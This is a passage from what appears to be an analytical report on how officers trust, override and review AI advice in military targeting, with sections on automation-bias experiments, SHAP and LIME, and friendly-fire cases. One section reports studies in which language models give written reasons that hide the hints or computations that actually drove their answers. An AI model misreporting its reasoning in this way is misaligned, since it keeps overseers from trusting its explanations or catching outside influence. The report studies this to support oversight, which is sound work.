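| Accuracy before hearing the robot | 72 percent | 65 percent |
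| Accuracy after it disagreed | 54 percent | 41 percent |

In the laboratory experiment, the robot disagreed in half of the trials, so accuracy over the whole task fell by roughly nine points, about half the loss shown in the table. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen. In the online experiment, people followed a humanlike robot only slightly more often than a machine that displayed its answer in a text box (68 versus 65 percent).

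"Overtrust" is accurate in the sense that people relied on worthless advice, but they had no way to know it was worthless. Those who changed their identifications in the laboratory had rated their confidence in their first answers at only 49 out of 100. Someone that unsure can reasonably change her mind after a second opinion from a machine built to process images. She would need either feedback or a second look at the image to discover her mistake, and the experiment provided neither. Many real decisions also lack these checks, so the result is worrying even if the participants behaved sensibly. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble military procedures for identifying threats, and they recommend repeating the work with trained personnel.

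### When cadets ignored the machine

An Australian experiment in which participants could see the scene for themselves found almost the opposite. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers video clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. The trainees controlled a simulated remote weapon and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct labels like those of object-recognition software, some had incorrect ones, and others had none. Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly.

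If the estimates come from a standard logit model, they imply that with the sharper footage in one set of clips, trainees chose correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger carried a rifle but only about 29 percent when he carried a camera. That would mean they usually shot the person with the camera. Correct labels did not noticeably prevent this, but they may have mattered a little, since with 81 people the margins of error leave room for an effect of about ten percentage points.

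Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees ignored the labels both because people trust their own eyes and because the instructions had warned that the labels might be wrong. The first explanation fits both experiments better. The warning can't be the whole explanation, since Holbrook's robot also told people that it could be wrong and they followed it anyway.

### Why the results differ

The ability to check the advice probably explains more than any other difference. People gave way most when they had only a fading memory to set against the machine's opinion, and least when they could watch the scene themselves. The other experiments fall roughly in between:

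| Experiment | Participants | What they could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 civilians | Nothing except memory | Gave way in 58 to 67 percent of disagreements |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 civilians | Part of the aircraft, briefly | Gave way in roughly half |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets | Part of the aircraft, briefly | Gave way in roughly a quarter |
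| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | More in the explained version | Trusted AI less than human officers |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | The whole scene | Labels had no detectable effect |

The table is weak evidence that civilians trust the machine too much and soldiers too little, because only the West Point study gave both groups the same task, and even there the cadets were much better at it. Skill may partly explain why military samples defer less, since people who are good at a task need less advice.

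People in these teams may also rely too little on the machine's advice. *Algorithm aversion* (Collins) describes experiments by Logg and colleagues (2019) in which professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithms less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Logg and colleagues also found that people's preference for an algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another adviser's. An experiment that compares AI with a human analyst can therefore produce a different result from one that compares it with the participant's own judgement.

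High stakes do not consistently make people wary of machines. In *Black Box Warfare*, aversion was strongest when many civilians might die, yet Holbrook's participants deferred to the machine despite the warning about children. This may be because Holbrook asked them to identify who was in a picture, which seems like a suitable task for a machine, while the Israeli personnel had to accept responsibility for a strike. Holbrook's participants were also less likely to change their identification if they had first thought the target was civilian, so they deferred less when deferring would have led them to kill.

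The effect of time pressure is hard to isolate. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, but those rounds had both shorter time limits and less visible aircraft. No experiment here compared officers who had ten seconds with officers who had ten minutes.

Working with a machine for longer might also change how people treat it. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control simulation. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which saving civilians meant more deaths overall. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human moved towards that option. The adviser then recommended the opposite,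 and 28 of those 30 changed their answers again.

One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," but as a group the cadets were swayed as often by the robot's advice as by the human's. What people say about trusting machines may therefore not reliably predict what they do. However, the sample was so small that the experiment could have missed a real difference of 25 percentage points. It also lacked a group that received no advice and a group that had only brief contact, so it can't show what effect the three months of contact had.

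### Has anyone shown that training works?

In the cadet study, Kahn and colleagues compared people who had chosen, and been admitted to, a military academy with people who had not. They did not train anyone, and they acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused the difference. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) nevertheless presents the study as evidence for training. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

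The cadets followed wrong advice less often, which should improve accuracy, but there is no comparable evidence that they made better use of correct advice. Background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice once the analysis accounted for membership of the West Point group, so a course about how AI works may not be what helps people resist it. Practice at the task itself, or at making decisions under pressure, might matter more.

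None of these experiments therefore shows whether training improves accuracy or merely changes how much advice people accept. In a proper trial, researchers would randomly assign half of a group of officers to the training, give all the officers the same mixture of right and wrong advice, and report *a* and *b* separately. A course that taught officers to distrust everything would lower *b*, so it would look like a success in a test that contained only wrong advice. But it would also lower *a*, and officers working with a good machine would become less accurate.

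Changing the procedure might work better than changing the people. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced overtrust. Two such measures are having people deliberate before they see the AI's advice and showing the advice only on request. Nobody has shown that these work for targeting, where they would also slow decisions down.

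### What a survey cannot show about an operations room

Most of these experiments already include one such safeguard. Horowitz and Kahn, Kahn and colleagues, and Holbrook and colleagues all made participants commit to an answer before they saw the advice. An officer using Maven may see the machine's detection before she has looked at the image, so she has no earlier answer to defend. The experiments may therefore understate how often people follow a machine when they see its answer first.

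The machine also made errors far more often than a good system would. Horowitz and Kahn's advisers were wrong half the time. If a machine were wrong in one case out of a hundred, about 90 percent of participants in a ten-round experiment would never see an error, and an officer who reviewed 200 nominations a day would see about two. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. A short survey with frequent errors can't reproduce the complacency that a consistently accurate machine can cause.

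The experiments did not test fatigue. The typical cadet finished the West Point survey in 12 minutes, and an officer in the eleventh hour of a night shift may behave differently. She may check the machine's output less because she is tired, or reject it more often because false alarms have irritated her, and the experiments don't show which is more likely.

They also measured only what people do with advice they receive. If the software fails to flag a school next to a target, the officer may assume nothing is there. Kahn and colleagues could not test for such errors of omission, because participants without advice had no second chance to answer.

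An operations room also has a commander who wants targets, colleagues who have already approved theirs, and written procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that if those procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, even unbiased staff can make bad decisions. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* lists people's stronger reaction to an algorithm's error than to a human's as one cause of the aversion. News of one notorious strike might therefore make a whole unit reject good advice for weeks.

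Armed forces could study much of this during their own long exercises. They could slip known errors into the list of nominations at a realistic rate and record how many the officers catch in the first hour and in the eleventh. They would also have to count the correct nominations that officers reject, or the staff who reject the most would look like the best.

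## What should the machine explain, to whom, and does it help?

An officer who reviews a long list of nominations needs a way to tell which to doubt. Explanations might help, and Maathuis is one of many researchers who want military AI to provide them. But a lawyer needs different information from an engineer, and an explanation can lead people to accept a machine's mistakes.

### Who needs to know what

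Suppose software has labelled a truck near a town as a mobile radar, and someone has nominated it for attack. Five people might ask why, at different times and for different purposes:

| Person | Time available | Question | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Seconds | Should I doubt this label? | A warning that the image is old, or that the software does badly in snow |
| Commander | Minutes or hours | What do we risk if the label is wrong? | What else the truck could be, and what an hour's delay might reveal |
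| Lawyer | Minutes to days | Have we done enough to verify the target? | Each source with its date, and a record of who checked it |
| Engineer | Days or weeks | Why does the software make this mistake? | The inputs that drove the score, in this case and many similar ones |
| Investigator | Weeks or months | What was on the screen, and who acted on it? | Saved copies of the inputs, the display and the software version |

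Only the engineer needs to know much about how the software works internally. The investigator depends on other people's earlier decisions, because the system has to save its records before anyone knows something has gone wrong. If engineers have updated the software, an explanation generated months later may describe a different program from the one that labelled the truck.

People who defend computer networks also differ in the explanations they need. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 security analysts and interviewed 24. When sorting new alerts, analysts mostly wanted a short reason and a next step, and one complained that "diving into deep algorithm explanations slows me down". A manager wanted to know what data or past incidents a confidence figure was based on.

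The analysts were also willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and came with evidence. That could be sensible if the explanations helped them catch the extra errors, but Rastogi and colleagues collected opinions and did not test this.

### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME and SHAP, the two explanation methods that Maathuis suggests, both work by changing a model's input and observing how the output changes.

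Rastogi and colleagues illustrate them with a line from a computer's log, which records a failed password for an invalid user called "admin" from a particular network address. To explain why a detector flagged this line, LIME takes five steps:

1. It makes many copies of the line, each with some of the words missing.
2. It runs the detector on every copy and records the scores.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
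4. It fits a simple formula to the scores, in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount.
5. It lists the words with the largest amounts, such as "failed password", "invalid user" and "admin".

The formula imitates the detector only for inputs close to this line, and may be badly wrong about others.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. In SHAP the members are features, or pieces of the input, and the earnings are the model's score. The method adds the features one at a time and notes how much each changes the score. It does this for every possible order and takes the average. The contribution of feature *i* is

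*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *n* is the number of features, the sum runs over every group *S* of features that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the size of that group, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the model has only the features in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Suppose a targeting model gives the truck a score of 0.10 with no evidence. With only feature A, a shape in a photograph, the score is 0.50. With only feature B, a radar signal, it is 0.30, and with both it is 0.90. Two features can arrive in two orders:

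| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| B, then A | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 |

SHAP therefore assigns 0.50 to the photograph and 0.30 to the signal. These contributions and the starting score of 0.10 add up to 0.90. LIME would produce the same two contributions if it gave all four versions of the input equal weight.

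Real models are harder to analyse. Twenty features can form more than a million groups, so SHAP programs usually work from a sample of them or use a shortcut that suits one kind of model. A model that takes photographs can't run without one, so engineers also have to choose a substitute to represent "no evidence", perhaps a blank or average image. A different substitute can change the contributions.

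### What the numbers leave out

Suppose the photograph is three years old. The truck may have left the day after it was taken, but A's contribution is still 0.50. That value is correct, because SHAP measures how much the photograph affects the score, not whether the photograph is a good reason to attack. If the photograph's date is not among the model's inputs, no analysis of those inputs will reveal it. The officer would learn more from a line of plain text such as "photograph, three years old; signal, this morning".

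An officer who does notice the date might subtract A's 0.50 from 0.90 and get 0.40, but the model's score without the photograph is 0.30. The figures differ because A and B together add 0.20 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and SHAP splits that extra 0.20 equally between them. If the unit nominates anything that scores at least 0.35, an officer who subtracts would keep the truck on the list, while one who reruns the model without the photograph would take it off. A counterfactual explanation, which reports what the output would have been with a different input, gives the officer the 0.30 directly.

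She also needs to know how far to trust the score, which SHAP does not show. Even flawless SHAP values would not have revealed that the Air Force tool of 2021 was overconfident.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which are easier to read than a list of each input's contribution and may be easier to believe. But the model generates these reasons as it generates any other text, and they may not describe what produced its answer.

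A model can give a right answer and describe a valid method without having used that method. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a simple example, found by tracing the computations inside Claude as it added two numbers. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked to explain its method, Claude described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

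Researchers can also test a model's explanations without looking inside it, by planting a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. Each model answered first without a hint and then with various hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. Whenever a model switched to the hinted answer, another AI model judged whether the first model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence.

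It did so in 70 percent of 10,276 cases, with individual models ranging from 40 to 90 percent. Larger models were not reliably better. The rate was only 36 percent when the hint was the model's own supposed earlier answer, and 54 percent when it was a professor's opinion. The professor result is more worrying for a headquarters, because a colonel's opinion might influence the software in the same way without appearing in the reasons it gives.

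The rates depend heavily on the test. A second method of judging the same texts, which began with a keyword search, gave 83 percent overall and 97 percent for the professor, probably because it counted any mention of him. Young cites an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues in which the model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39 percent of the time. Young used more explicit hints and found a rate of 75 percent for the same model.

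*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Similarly, an officer might give her true reasons for doubting a target but leave out the colleague's remark that made her look again. Hint tests may therefore make models look less faithful than they are. The omission still matters for oversight, because a reviewer needs to know if a colonel's opinion changed the result.

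Models can also give misleading reasons without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that they answered ordinary questions with justifications that hid a bias, or with plainly illogical shortcuts. Reasoning models did better than others but still had the problem.

What an officer can learn about an answer depends heavily on whether the screen also shows the model's reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the models in Young's experiment mentioned the hint in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. One OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. A system that displays only the answer should at least save the reasoning for investigators.

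These experiments used quiz questions and arithmetic, so they do not show how often explanations on a targeting platform are misleading. But they suggest a better check than asking the model to elaborate. If the model cites this morning's radar signal as its reason for the label, the officer can delete the signal and run the model again, several times if its answers vary. If the label stays the same, the signal was not necessary to the answer, and the stated reason was incomplete at best. Lawyers should be especially careful, because a legal justification like those Claude drafted on Maven could be legally sound without reflecting why the software ranked the target highly.

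### Wood's case for teamwork over explanation

The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that explanations mainly help the people who design and repair AI systems. He thinks people who use the systems in war benefit far more from good teamwork with them.

He starts from weapons that contain little or no AI, such as missiles that home in on radar emissions. Soldiers need to know when such a missile will work, but they can learn this without knowing why it works. If a more advanced weapon operates without supervision, nobody reads its explanations during the mission. An explanation beforehand wouldn't be useful either, because a list of everything that might affect the weapon's choices would be either too long to read or incomplete.

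A person who supervises the weapon has a similar problem and less time to deal with it. She can't study a long explanation in combat, and a short one may leave out the factor that is wrong. A short explanation can also look convincing when it means very little. Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which heat maps show the parts of a dog's photograph that influenced an image classifier. The maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look almost the same, but someone who saw only the husky map would probably find it persuasive.

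Finally, Wood worries that commanders may treat explainability as a "check box" and give the system to people who have barely used it, assuming anyone can interpret the explanations.

Wood's historical example is the USS Vincennes, the warship that shot down an airliner in 1988. Kahn and colleagues blame the disaster on the rejection of correct advice, while Wood blames failures of teamwork, including overconfidence in the ship's Aegis system and a poor interface. Because the case can illustrate both too much trust and too little, it is not strong evidence for either. A poor interface is also partly a failure of explanation, if explaining includes showing people the facts they need.

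Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, provide better evidence for Wood in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*. In a small trial, they added SHAP explanations to the software of 11 analysts defending a live network. Over 43 days, the analysts promoted eight alerts for further investigation and opened the new explanations for two of them. With an older explanation tool, they had done so for two out of nine. The researchers found no improvement in the accuracy of decisions. In interviews, three people who maintained the AI model showed more interest in checking its outputs, as Wood would predict. The feature they missed most was a figure for the model's confidence.

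Seventeen events are too few to measure accuracy. The analysts also agreed with the model in 15 of the 16 events where it gave a definite answer, so explanations had few chances to change anyone's mind. The analysts had to open a second program to see an explanation, and some had missed the training session. The trial shows that busy people may ignore an explanation they have to look for, but not what would happen if the most important fact appeared next to the alert.

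Wood's argument about heat maps and long lists of factors is persuasive for the middle of a fight. It applies less well to planning, where officers may have hours. His division of people into designers and users also leaves no clear place for the lawyer, and people without engineering knowledge can still see the problem with a three-year-old photograph.

### Could soldiers handle software as they handle dogs?

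In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) develops his alternative, in which soldiers become "handlers" of AI systems, much as some now handle dogs. A good handler can't read a dog's mind but knows when it is likely to misbehave. In the 2024 paper, Wood distinguishes six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy. When Buddy knows there is food nearby, he sniffs faster and more frantically, but that description is little use to a stranger who doesn't know how fast he normally sniffs.

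Under this proposal, the handler would join the project while engineers were still training the system. She would learn what data they used, watch the system make mistakes and try to trick it into making more. During operations, she would have to hold the system back if using it looked unlawful or too dangerous. Afterwards, she would help technicians find faults and have some say over retraining. Wood accepts that explanations could help a handler who knows the system this well, though they might also dull her instincts.

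Early involvement is a good idea, since someone who has spent weeks making a system fail should know more about its limits than someone who has read the manual. But the comparison with dogs doesn't hold for several features of software.

The most serious difference is that software can change overnight, as Maven's algorithms did during the war in Ukraine. The handler's instincts are then based on the previous version, and she may trust them more than she should. Giving handlers a say over retraining, as Wood suggests, would at least let her know that a change was coming, but not how the new version would behave.

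Relearning could take a while. Suppose an update introduces a fault that affects one nomination in 500. An officer who reviews 50 nominations a day would encounter it once every ten days on average, and might not recognise it the first time. She may never even find out that the nomination was wrong, because she may never learn what was inside the building, whereas a dog's handler can usually see within minutes that the dog has followed the wrong scent.

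Wood acknowledges that one fault can spread across many networked machines, while a dog's bad day affects only that dog. But because the machines are copies with the same faults, what one handler learns can help the others. A hundred handlers, each reviewing 50 nominations a day, would together meet the new fault about ten times a day. If they reported their cases to one place, somebody could spot the pattern within a day or two, provided the handlers could tell which nominations were wrong.

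Maven has far too many users for all of them to take part in its training. A more practical version of the proposal would give each major system a small team of handlers, who would try to break every update before release and send users a list of changes. Commanders could postpone updates during an operation unless the old version had a dangerous fault. This version keeps Wood's best idea but gives up the close bond between one person and one system, so most users would still depend on what the handlers wrote down.

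It may be better to lose some of that bond. Wood recounts that one bomb-disposal soldier brought in a broken robot with tears in his eyes and asked the repair shop to put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Armed forces buy such machines partly to spare soldiers those risks. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the AI program rather than the vehicle that carries it, so that the handler would keep the same partner if the vehicle were lost.

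Wood offers no experiment showing that handlers predict a system better than other trained users do. He concedes in a footnote that pet owners do not always predict their animals' behaviour correctly, and that some technical knowledge is also necessary.

### Does an explanation improve decisions?

People may accept more of a machine's advice after reading an explanation without getting any better at judging it. As before, *q* is the share of disagreements in which the machine is right, and *a* and *b* are how often the person follows it when it is right and when it is wrong. If an explanation raises both *a* and *b* by the same amount *d*, her accuracy on the disputed questions changes by

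(2*q* − 1)*d*

Suppose an explanation makes her follow the machine ten percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Her accuracy rises by 6 points if the machine is right in 80 percent of disagreements, but falls by 4 points if it is right in 30 percent. An explanation that improves her judgement should widen the gap between *a* and *b*.

Few studies measure this. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced Israeli personnel's aversion to AI, but there was no agreed right answer on which strikes to approve. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, did use cases with known answers. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students sorted simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false alarms, with AI recommendations and four kinds of explanation:

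| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with optional written reasons | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

People made better decisions with counterfactual explanations than with written reasons alone, but they took longer and found the work harder. Written reasons were quick to read, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Rajhans still recommends written reasons as the main explanation for junior analysts, with counterfactuals as a backup.

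The study had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show that any of the four kinds was better than none. Each participant judged only four alerts with each kind, for a total of 96 decisions per kind, so the difference between 78 and 82 percent is about four decisions. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, does not report how often the AI was right, so nobody can calculate *a* and *b*. The paper's "trust calibration" score came from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system, so it doesn't measure calibration, which would require comparing their trust with the system's performance.

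Wording and presentation may matter as much as the kind of explanation. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses*, another simulation of alert sorting, found that the phrasing of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts could lead analysts to over-reliance or lasting scepticism. The same analysts could therefore treat two equally accurate systems very differently.

A simulated cyber analyst built for US military research comes closer to the work of a planning team. *Simulated Cyber Analyst for Network Vulnerability Assessment* (Wang, Karpurapu and Holder, 2022) describes software that acts as a junior analyst to a human senior analyst. The software studies past attacks on a network, guesses which known hacking group was responsible and predicts its next step. The person then has to protect three simulated networks, each with 10 or 11 machines, but has too few staff hours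 to fix every weakness. Once the person has allocated the hours, the simulation shows which machines the attackers have compromised.

Wang and colleagues first tried a decision tree, which justified its guess with a list of attack techniques. The list was accurate but could contain 11 items, and novices would have found it hard to follow. The team chose a method called nearest neighbours instead, which shows the hacking groups whose habits most resemble the attack and how close each match is. The closeness serves as a confidence score, but a close match is not necessarily likely to be right, especially if one group is imitating another.

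The choice also reduced accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' results, naive Bayes was more accurate than both nearest neighbours and the decision tree, which they describe as the best performers. It identified the right group in 98.5 percent of test cases, compared with 93.2 percent for nearest neighbours, which made more than four times as many mistakes. This loss was probably unnecessary, because naive Bayes adds up the evidence from each technique separately and is fairly easy to explain.

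The paper describes only the design and lists an experiment with people as one of the next steps, so it provides no evidence that the explanations improve a planner's decisions.

Much the same is true of explanations for software that recognises vehicles and other objects. *From transparency to trust* (2026), the outline of a doctoral project on explaining object detection in defence, describes the practical contribution of such explanations to trustworthy AI as still limited. The project will end with an experiment on whether explanations lead to well-founded trust or to over-reliance when the machine's reliability changes. To tell these apart, the researchers would need to make the detector worse partway through, for instance by adding snow to the images, and see whether people given explanations notice sooner than people without them.

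## What does it take for a person to control the team's decisions?

An explanation is useful only to someone who has time to read it and can act on what she learns. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, write that definitions of meaningful human control usually ask for trained and informed operators, a way to intervene in time, a predictable machine and a system of accountability. For the person who approves targets, this comes down to five conditions:

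| Condition | What she needs | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The evidence, its sources and the machine's uncertainty | Decision records with blank fields |
| Time | A deadline longer than a competent review takes | Very short reviews, or a growing queue |
| Competence | The skill to do the task without the machine | Planted errors that she misses when working unaided |
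| Authority | Permission to refuse, and superiors who accept refusals | No rejections, although the machine is known to make mistakes |
| Ability to change the outcome | A way to stop the attack before it is too late | Stop orders that arrive late in exercises |

Most of these signs come from *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI models that build, defend and test software. They are useful because an organisation can measure them, whereas almost any organisation will say that its reviewers are competent and free to refuse.

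Formal authority may not be enough for a person to control the team's decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats willingness to intervene as a separate requirement. For example, an officer may have permission to refuse a target nomination but approve it because her commander wants more targets.

The power to override a machine is also of little use to people who don't understand the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of software that Boeing added to its 737 Max airliner to prevent stalls. Pilots could override the software, but Boeing had told them too little about it. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

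People can lose competence if the machine does most of the work. In 2009 the autopilot of an Air France jet shut off after ice disrupted the jet's speed measurements. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. The case raised concern that automation had eroded pilots' skills. People in this position risk becoming a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they could not really control.

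Whether a person can change the outcome depends partly on the software. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes that people should be able to reject an output without breaking the workflow, and that no output should trigger an attack directly. Buyers would have to ask for these features early. But *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that the Pentagon's software acquisition process doesn't require a dedicated document on human oversight. A team buying targeting software could therefore follow the process without working out how an officer would override the software.

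### How long does each nomination get?

Suppose ten reviewers each work a twelve-hour shift and together face 1,000 nominations a day. They have 7,200 minutes, or 7.2 minutes for each nomination. If everyone spends two hours of the shift on meals, briefings and handovers, that falls to 6 minutes. If two people also have to review every nomination, it falls to 3 minutes. Nominations won't arrive evenly. With five reviewers on duty and one assigned to each nomination, an hour that brought 200 nominations would leave 90 seconds for each.

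Seven minutes may be enough to confirm from a new image that a radar hasn't moved since yesterday, but finding out who else uses a building could take hours. Reviewers could spend 3 minutes on each of 800 routine cases, which would leave 24 minutes for each of the other 200. But a school mistakenly classed as routine would then get only 3 minutes of review.

Spending a full hour on every nomination would require 84 reviewers or a cut to 120 nominations a day. Commanders may prefer to speed up approvals instead. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers who spent as little as 20 seconds checking a target from an AI system before approving it, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. At that speed, one officer could get through all 1,000 nominations in less than six hours.

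### Why a second check has to be independent

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong. Reviewers with their own sources, such as a new image or a recent report from someone nearby, catch 80 of the errors and let 20 through. Reviewers who use the same faulty database as the software catch 10 and let 90 through.

The two groups could be equally skilled. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors that arose elsewhere and none of those that came from the database they are reading, a catch rate of 10 percent means that the database caused 87 or 88 of the 100 errors. Giving these reviewers an hour instead of seven minutes would hardly help, because they would still be reading the same wrong information.

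Adding reviewers might not help either. If a second team with different sources caught 80 percent of the 20 errors that the first independent team had missed, only 4 would remain. But a second team using the faulty database would probably catch the same 10 errors as the first team that used it, leaving 90. An approval signed by three people who relied on the same database may therefore have had the benefit of only one check.

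A second check helps only to the extent that it is independent, meaning it can be right when the first is wrong. Outdated intelligence, the apparent cause of the Minab strike, is the kind of error a second check misses if it relies on the same source as the first. Reviewers also need to know where their sources got their information, since two databases may have copied the same old map.

A commander can detect some weak reviewing by counting rejections. In this example, each reviewer handles 100 nominations a day, and one in ten is wrong. If the errors are spread at random, the chance that all 100 are correct is about one in 38,000, so a reviewer who approves them all has almost certainly approved mistakes. The test is weaker when the machine is more accurate. If only one nomination in 100 were wrong, a reviewer would have no wrong nominations to reject on more than a third of days.

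Counting rejections also doesn't show whether reviewers reject the right nominations. A test with planted errors can show this, but some of the errors have to be in the database itself, or the test will cover only mistakes that reviewers can see.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Both have modes ranging from manual identification of each radar track to automatic firing, which a person can halt. Kahn and colleagues compare them because the machines work in similar ways but the two services use them very differently:

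| | Army's Patriot | Navy's Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of automation | Automatic firing mode was the default in 2002 guidance | Preference for human decisions, even when automatic functions are on |
| Training | Critics said it favoured "rote drills" over judgement | A 1991 manual warned sailors that equipment might be faulty |
| Command practice | React quickly, engage early and trust the system | Several qualified sailors help to identify a track |

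During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published a report on Patriot by the Army psychologist John Hawley, attributes the shootings to a mix of human and machine failures. According to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*, the Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly, and the Patriot crew apparently lacked training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the mistake.

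Some of Patriot's friendly-fire incidents that year happened in semi-automatic mode, after a person confirmed the engagement of a mislabeled track. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

The Navy's approach has also failed. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft. Even the Navy's scepticism about its equipment could be dangerous. The 1991 manual told sailors that the system for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty, but also that they must assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and it had not replied correctly.

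In December 2024, a month after CSET published its study, the crew of another Navy cruiser made a similar mistake. The USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American Super Hornet jets over the Red Sea. The first hit a jet after its crew had ejected, and the second narrowly missed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found the data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, and the system for identifying friendly aircraft had been faulty for weeks. The cruiser's crew wrongly believed that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. On the carrier, the strike group's lawyer noticed that a supposed enemy missile was showing as friendly, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

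The Gettysburg's captain had a team to check his judgement, but the team shared his mistaken belief about what was in the sky. This resembles the reviewers who all read one faulty database, except that here people held the mistaken belief and the machines might have corrected it. Bad information doesn't fully excuse the captain, though. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found his decision neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given what he knew. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, which presumably means nobody challenged him strongly enough.

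These cases do not show which service has the safer approach. The Vincennes killed far more people than the Patriot shootings did, but all of them were aboard one airliner. A fair comparison would require knowing how many aircraft each system had tracked and correctly left alone. Kahn and colleagues conclude that either approach can fail, and recommend that organisations set standards for users' understanding and revise their policies as the technology changes. The Gettysburg case suggests that at least one person should also check the target against a source the rest of the team is not using, and be able to stop the engagement.

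### Making the decision in advance

Air-defence crews may have only seconds to decide, so it could be better to make some of their decisions the day before. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) at the Dutch research organisation TNO call this prior control. People make the moral decisions beforehand and the machine carries them out. A guided torpedo is a simple example, because the crew chooses the target before launch. The limits planners set for cyber operations work similarly.

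Making a decision is harder to distinguish from carrying it out when the instructions are less specific. A mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain ship has some room for error. An uncrewed boat ordered to attack anything it classifies as a threat has so much room for error that the machine arguably makes the decision.

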